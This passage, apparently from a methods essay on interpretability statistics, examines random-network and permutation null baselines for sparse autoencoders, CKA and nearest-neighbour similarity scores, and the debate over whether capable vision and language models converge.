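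The calculation is sound, but a direction doesn't have to match a feature exactly to represent it. Let $r$ be a direction's random start and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with its start is 0.8, so it obeys the restriction, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where chance cosines have a standard deviation of 1/48. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore about 29 standard deviations from zero.

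A cosine of 0.8 with its random start allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so the learned part can supply 36 per cent of its squared length. A direction that starts orthogonal to a given feature can then reach a cosine of at most 0.6 with that feature. The closest of the 73,728 random starts will typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, which raises the limit to 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter restrictions. The table shows how much room each one leaves for learning.

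| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | In chance standard deviations | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 29 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 21 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 15 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They take the stable probing and editing scores as evidence that these tests don't require learned directions. But even the tightest restriction allows a cosine far beyond chance. The random part of each direction may also interfere little with editing, since Lee and Heimersheim found that isotropic random perturbations changed GPT-2's output less than realistic ones did.

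This geometry shows only that the directions could have learned features. A researcher could test whether they did by subtracting each direction's random initial value and comparing the remainder with the directions of a fully trained SAE. If the remainders match the trained directions far better than random directions do, the restricted SAE learned many of the same features.

The same caution applies to the observation that led Korznikov and colleagues to this version. After a tenth of training, a normal SAE's explained variance had reached 0.82, close to its final 0.86, while its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their random starting points. A cosine of 0.8 means the directions had already turned by about 37 degrees, and they may have kept turning. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction settles before the dictionary becomes reproducible,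 so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the directions have stopped changing.

#### The fully frozen versions

The geometric objection doesn't apply to a fully frozen decoder, because its directions never move. Its explained variance is close to the value expected by chance. The formula above gives 0.41 for the best 160 of 73,728 isotropic random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and the isotropic frozen decoders in Gemma scored 0.40 to 0.46. For Llama, the formula gives 0.30, and the measured values were 0.27 and 0.29. This fits the paper's suggestion, which it doesn't claim to have proved, that the encoder mostly learns to choose from a random dictionary.

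However, the encoder still trains when the decoder is frozen, and the interpretability and probing tests use only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a random encoder would have been enough. The frozen decoder in the table also started from covariance-matched directions, so it already contained some information about Gemma's activations.

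Freezing the encoder is a stricter control for probing, and the frozen version still scored 0.64. Searching a large dictionary may explain much of that score. If the noise is the same in every direction and two classes differ by 11 standard deviations along the best direction, the closest of 73,728 random directions, with a cosine of about 0.09, separates them by one standard deviation. That is enough to classify 69 per cent correctly. The harmful and harmless prompts in Varshney's study differed by far more than that. A single good latent is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned a concept.

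The results from fully frozen SAEs support a narrower conclusion than the headline scores suggest. Probing hardly distinguishes learned dictionaries from random ones, but reconstruction clearly does, as does editing in the one Gemma layer where trained SAEs edit well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has also narrowed its conclusion. The first version's abstract concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, while the revised paper describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

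In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which supplied the probing and editing tests used here. Two of its other measures failed several checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The remaining measures varied more between repeated evaluations of the same SAE, and separated SAEs less well, than researchers had assumed. On a test with little power, a random baseline can score close to a trained SAE even if the trained one is much better.

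### What passing the control means

A measurement is evidence that training created a structure only if it gives a different result on a random network. This requirement doesn't apply to every claim about a network. In the experiment by Staats and colleagues with two frozen random layers, the later layers learned to rely on the random ones, so the random layers mattered even though training never changed them.

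Passing a randomised-network control is not enough to confirm an explanation, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways at once. For example, a language model that had learned only word frequencies would also differ from a random network. Matched training runs, like those used for fine-tuning updates, can rule out some of these simpler explanations.

Part-of-speech probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on all the random networks, which is good evidence that training made parts of speech easier to read from the activations. This comparison doesn't show that BERT uses the information to make predictions, which only an intervention can test.

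Méloux and colleagues call removing dead-salmon results "a very low bar" partly because many interpretability questions have several answers that fit the same data. For example, two incompatible accounts of how a network does arithmetic could both reproduce its answers and score far above any random network. To choose between them, a researcher needs an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results.

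## Constructing and reporting a calibration distribution

Researchers can build a calibration distribution by running a method on random networks, shuffling labels, shuffling pairs of items or substituting unrelated concepts. The steps are the same in each case.

1. State the null hypothesis, the situation that the researcher wants to rule out. "The networks aren't similar" is too vague to simulate. "How one network represents an item is no help in predicting how the other represents it" is precise enough.
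2. Decide what to randomise and what to preserve. Only the relation in the claim should be random. The number of items, the width of the networks and the uneven spread of their activations also affect the score, so they should stay as they are.
3. Run the whole analysis on every randomised copy. A researcher who tries 30 layers and reports the best one has to try all 30 on each copy too.
4. Compare the observed value with the results by calculating a p-value and one or more quantiles. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that 95 per cent of the randomised scores fall below.

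### When shuffling is valid

A permutation test is valid if the items are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that every way of pairing them was equally likely. The observed score is then one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled scores. With 99 shuffles, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. With n shuffles, the chance is 1 in n + 1, whatever the shape of the distribution.

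Clustered samples break exchangeability. Suppose a researcher takes 50 passages from each of 20 documents and measures two unrelated quantities that are constant within a document. There are only 20 independent observations, so the correlation between the two quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Shuffling individual passages splits up the documents and gives a null distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.03. An ordinary chance correlation of 0.23 then appears to be seven standard deviations from zero.

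The remedy is to shuffle whole documents, which keeps their passages together and restores the standard deviation of 0.23. Shuffling passages only within their own document instead tests whether the relation holds beyond differences between documents. Whole-document shuffles need enough documents, because five can be arranged in only 120 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1/120.

### Two similarity scores and their baselines

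To compare two networks, a researcher runs both on the same $n$ items and collects the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per item, after subtracting the mean activation. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is also a cosine similarity. If we list the inner products between all pairs of items in each network, CKA is the cosine between the two lists. It is 1 if one network's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's.

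Two unrelated networks don't score 0. Suppose both have width $d$ and a variance of 1 in every dimension. There are $d^2$ covariances between a dimension of one network and a dimension of the other. They should all be zero, but each estimate from $n$ items has a variance of about $1/n$, so their squares add up to about $d^2/n$. Within one network, the $d$ variances are near 1 and the covariances are again noise, so the squares add up to about $d + d^2/n$. Dividing gives

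$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d},$$

which is close to $d/n$ when there are many more items than dimensions. With 1,024 items, the baseline is 0.06 at 64 dimensions, 0.43 at 768 and 0.80 at 4,096.

Uneven activations lower this baseline, because it depends on the effective dimension of the activations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles as

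$$\frac{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff},X}\; d_{\text{eff},Y}}}{n-1},$$

with both effective dimensions computed from the sample. In the earlier example, where one of 4,096 directions has 10 per cent of the variance, the effective dimension is about 89 in a sample of 1,024 items. The baseline is then 0.09 instead of 0.80.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local score. For each item, the researcher finds the $k$ closest other items in each network and calculates the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The score is the average share over all items. If the networks are unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbours in one list has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being in the other, so the baseline is

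$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, the score expected by chance is 0.0098 regardless of network width, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.001. A score of 0.03 would therefore be far above chance, while a CKA of 0.8 might not be.

### Calibrated scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić turn these ideas into a general procedure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They recompute the score after each of $K$ shuffles of the rows of $Y$. As in the test against random networks, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the observed pairing, all divided by $K+1$. The added 1 counts the observed pairing as one of the possible pairings. Without it, a score higher than every shuffle would have a p-value of 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

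A p-value doesn't show how large a similarity is, so they also define a calibrated score,

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

for measures with a maximum of 1. The threshold $\tau$ is the 95% quantile of the shuffled scores and the observed score together. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th of the 501 values in ascending order. A calibrated score of 0 means that the observed score is within the normal range for chance, and identical representations still score 1.

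Calibration can change which pair of networks looks more similar. Two wide networks with a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.81 have a calibrated score of 0.21, while two narrow networks with a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.06 have a calibrated score of 0.26.

#### Searching over layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 layer pairs. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of comparisons, as it does when searching an SAE dictionary for the best match.

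To account for the search over layer pairs, Gröger and colleagues recompute the score for every pair in each shuffle and keep only the maximum. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of a network. Neighbouring layers are usually very similar, so shuffling them separately would create more independent chances of a high score than there were in the real search.

They tested this on artificial networks whose layers were independent random numbers. The maximum raw CKA across layer pairs rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores, but calibrating the maximum itself removed the inflation.

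### Do capable networks converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

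Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and took the highest score over all layer pairs. The table shows the correlation between each score and the capability of the language model.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
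|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that most of the apparent convergence in CKA came from larger models being wider and deeper. They instead proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic version, because networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

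Gröger and colleagues show that raw scores can be misleading in a test of CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which counts only items that are extremely close together. Nearly every item is then similar only to itself, in any network, so the raw scores were close to 1. After calibration, the scores were about 0, and most were not significant. The researchers infer that the models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are.

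A correlation of 0.45 is still sizeable, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, from three families. With 12 independent points, a correlation would need to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

#### Did the calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove or reverse a trend in CKA. The threshold for the maximum depends mostly on the highest baseline, which may come from a different layer than the highest score. The table gives an invented example with two layers per model, using each layer's baseline as its threshold.

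| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A, score and baseline | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.45 and 0.10 |
| Layer B, score and baseline | 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.35 |
| Layer A calibrated alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Layer B calibrated alone | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Maximum, calibrated | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Both layers of the larger model are more similar to the vision model than the smaller model's layers are, but the calibrated maximum is lower. This happens because the maximum comes from layer A, while the threshold comes from layer B, whose effective dimension is higher in the larger model.

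In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum CKA changed its trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

After calibration, the correlation between unbiased CKA and capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01, which also needs explaining. Unbiased CKA already corrects for the number of items. By Shi and colleagues' formulas, its average over shuffles is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 for 1,024 items, so calibration should lower the scores very little, even after a search over layers. Chance similarity is therefore too small to have caused the drop, unless the unbiased scores of different models were within a few hundredths of each other.

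The p-value for the maximum is still valid because the shuffles include the same search, but using the calibrated maximum to rank models is problematic. Fixing the layers beforehand avoids the mismatch between layers. Another option is to express each layer pair's score in standard deviations of its own null distribution, take the maximum, and repeat both steps in every shuffle.

#### Local or global agreement

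*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) raises a different objection. CKA is global and depends on distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which items are close. Either difference could explain the contrast between their results.

To separate the two, they added a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. With 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of these links that two models' trees share. For unrelated models, the score averages $2/n$ for $n$ items, or about 0.002 here.

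You and colleagues used the same 204 pairs and the same calibration. The overlap between trees generally rose with model size, as the overlap between nearest neighbours did, and the two calibrated scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about the distance involved. At a setting where a 10 per cent disagreement reduces the weight to about 0.39, the average scores fell to 39 per cent of their original value for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. The trend with model size also flattened as the penalty for disagreement became stricter. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

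The minimum spanning tree score is weaker evidence for global agreement than it looks, because it mostly repeats a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$. Shi and colleagues point out that the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half the tree. In the image and text models they studied, about 88 per cent of the shared links were of this kind. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that this number grows with model size.

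The local result depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) searches collections of up to 15 million images and captions. In the larger collections, each model's nearest match for an item is closer, but the vision and language models' matches are often no longer the same. With $k$ fixed at 10, the overlap collapses. But the chance baseline also falls, from 0.0098 for 1,024 items to 0.00001 for a million, so a lower raw score isn't necessarily closer to chance. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, because the ten nearest of a million items are much closer together than the ten nearest of a thousand. In their tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when they raised $k$ in proportion to the number of items.

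Huh and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to these papers. The best-supported finding is that an item's ten nearest neighbors, out of roughly a thousand items, overlap more between language and vision models when the language model is more capable. Convergence in overall geometry remains uncertain because the calibrated trend in CKA depends heavily on how researchers choose the layers.

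### The limits of a "no relationship" null

All 204 pairs in the study by Gröger and colleagues were significant for both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours, even those with the smallest models. Most had the lowest p-value the test could give. The p-values therefore couldn't distinguish the Platonic hypothesis from the Aristotelian one, so Gröger and colleagues base their argument on how the calibrated scores change with capability.

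Shuffling captions among images removes every connection between them, so any shared distinction is enough to reject this null. Two networks that only separated maps from portraits would have a CKA of 1. To claim more, a researcher needs a null that preserves this simple distinction, such as one that shuffles captions only among images of the same kind. Any similarity beyond that null would have to come from finer details.

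When two networks receive the same inputs, a shuffle test can't show that training made them similar. Random networks preserve some of the structure of their inputs, so two untrained networks given the same text could also score above the shuffled baseline. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated CKA scores of 0 for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has much less structure to preserve than text.

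### How many draws

A calibration distribution built from random draws has sampling error. The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be, which matters most when a study makes many comparisons.

Both Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It sorts the $m$ p-values in ascending order and finds the largest $j$ for which

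$$p_{(j)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{j}{m}.$$

It then accepts the first $j$ results. With 200 shuffles, no p-value can be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005. For 204 pairs, the condition can't hold unless $j$ is at least 21, so the procedure would accept either no pairs or at least 21. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles for their artificial data but 500 for the 204 real pairs, which lowers the minimum from 21 to 9. Since every pair was significant, this limit didn't affect their result. If only one pair of 204 were truly related, detecting it would take at least 4,079 shuffles.

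The quantiles also have an error. For a quantile $q$ estimated from $K$ independent draws, it is typically about

$$\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{K}},$$

where $f$ is the density of the null distribution at that quantile. Four times as many draws halve the error. It is larger for extreme quantiles because few draws land near them. The table applies this to absolute cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, for which the exact limits are 0.0306 and 0.0514.

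| Draws | Smallest p-value | Error of a p-value near 0.05 | Error of the 95% limit | Error of the 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0021 | Too few draws |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

With 10,000 draws, a researcher couldn't reliably tell whether a cosine of 0.05 is above or below the 99.9% limit, because the standard error of the estimated limit is 0.0014, the same as the gap between the limit and 0.05.

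Gröger and colleagues found that their thresholds were stable after about 50 shuffles, and they recommend at least 200. This is reasonable for a 95% threshold when the null distribution is narrow. For mutual nearest neighbours, 500 shuffles leave an error of only about 0.0001. Running more shuffles is usually practical, because the inner products and neighbour lists are computed only once and each shuffle just relabels the items. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per layer pair on a 2017 graphics card (Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti).

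Drawing more directions reduces only this random error. A million isotropic directions would give a precise 95% limit of 0.0306, but that limit would still be too low for directions estimated from uneven activations.

### A model report for a cosine of 0.05

The table uses invented numbers to show how a researcher could report a cosine of 0.05 between two concept directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

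| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Observed value | Cosine of 0.05 between difference-of-means directions for concepts A and B at layer 16 |
| Data | 1,000 prompts per class, with no prompt used for both directions |
| Null hypothesis | B's direction is no more closely aligned with A's than the direction for an arbitrary concept is |
| Construction | Directions for 499 other concepts, computed with the same method, templates and sample size, each compared with A's direction |
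| Quantiles of the null | 2.5%: −0.065; 50%: 0.00; 97.5%: 0.065 |
| p-value | 0.13 (64 of the 499 cosines were at least as far from zero) |
| Number of comparisons | One, chosen before the measurement |
| 95% resampling interval | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Number format | Model in bf16, averages and cosine in fp32; running the model in fp32 changed the cosine by less than 0.001 |
| Digits | Two decimal places, because sampling error is about 0.02 |

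The conclusion here depends on the null distribution. The same cosine has a p-value of 0.0014 against isotropic random directions but is ordinary against other concepts in the same model, because cosines between directions computed from uneven activations vary more. Covariance-matched random vectors would take less compute but give a less realistic null. Including many concepts related to A among the other concepts would make the null too wide.

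The resampling interval and the null quantiles measure different things. To compute the interval, the researcher repeatedly samples the original prompts with replacement and recomputes both directions and their cosine. An interval of 0.01 to 0.09 means that the cosine is probably above zero, but the null quantiles show that many unrelated concepts have cosines just as large. If several prompts share a template, the researcher should resample whole templates, for the same reason that a shuffle has to keep whole documents together.

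Resampling also adds more noise to the estimated directions, which moves their cosines towards zero. In the earlier example with 100 prompts per class, the squared length of an estimated direction was 107, of which 82 was noise. Resampling adds roughly another 82, so an observed cosine of 0.05 would average about 0.03 across the resamples. With data this noisy, it is better to centre the interval on the observed value and use the resamples only to set its width.

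If the researcher had searched 40 layers for the highest cosine, every null draw would have to include the same search. To claim that the concepts differ, the researcher would also have to report a ceiling from repeated estimates of the same direction.

#### Three recent papers compared with the model

You and colleagues come closest to this model. They describe the null, include the search over layers in all 500 shuffles, and state the significance level and the correction for 204 pairs. They apply that correction separately to each measure and each level of strictness about distances, giving 12 sets of 204 tests. The main thing to add would be an interval from resampling the 1,024 items. All 204 pairs use the same images and captions, so an unusual selection would affect every score together, and shuffling doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a new selection.

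*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* needs a different null for one of its results. It reports correlations between the score a search model gives a passage for a query and two simple properties of the passage, including how predictable its wording is. The correlations range from 0.003 to 0.033 in size, and the paper calls all of them statistically significant, based on about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. If those pairs were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.00013, and even 0.003 would be 23 standard deviations from zero.

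But the pairs are not independent, because they are grouped by query and a passage has the same wording every time it appears. If the pairs contain only as much information as 400,000 independent ones, a correlation of 0.003 is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. A better null distribution would come from shuffling the properties among passages, so that each passage keeps the same value across all queries. Effect size also matters, because a correlation of 0.033 explains only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores.

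In their study of code models, Diera and colleagues report only the average of their random-pair baseline, so readers can't tell how unusual a given cosine is. Their 11 languages give 55 cosines between language averages, so the closest pair is picked from 55. The 7,735 programs are also clustered, because they solve only 961 problems. To build a calibration distribution for the claim that two languages are unusually close, a researcher could shuffle the language labels among solutions to the same problem, recompute all 55 cosines and record the highest each time. Shuffling would preserve the content of the problems but remove the differences in program length between languages, so the researcher would still have to match lengths first, as Diera and colleagues did.
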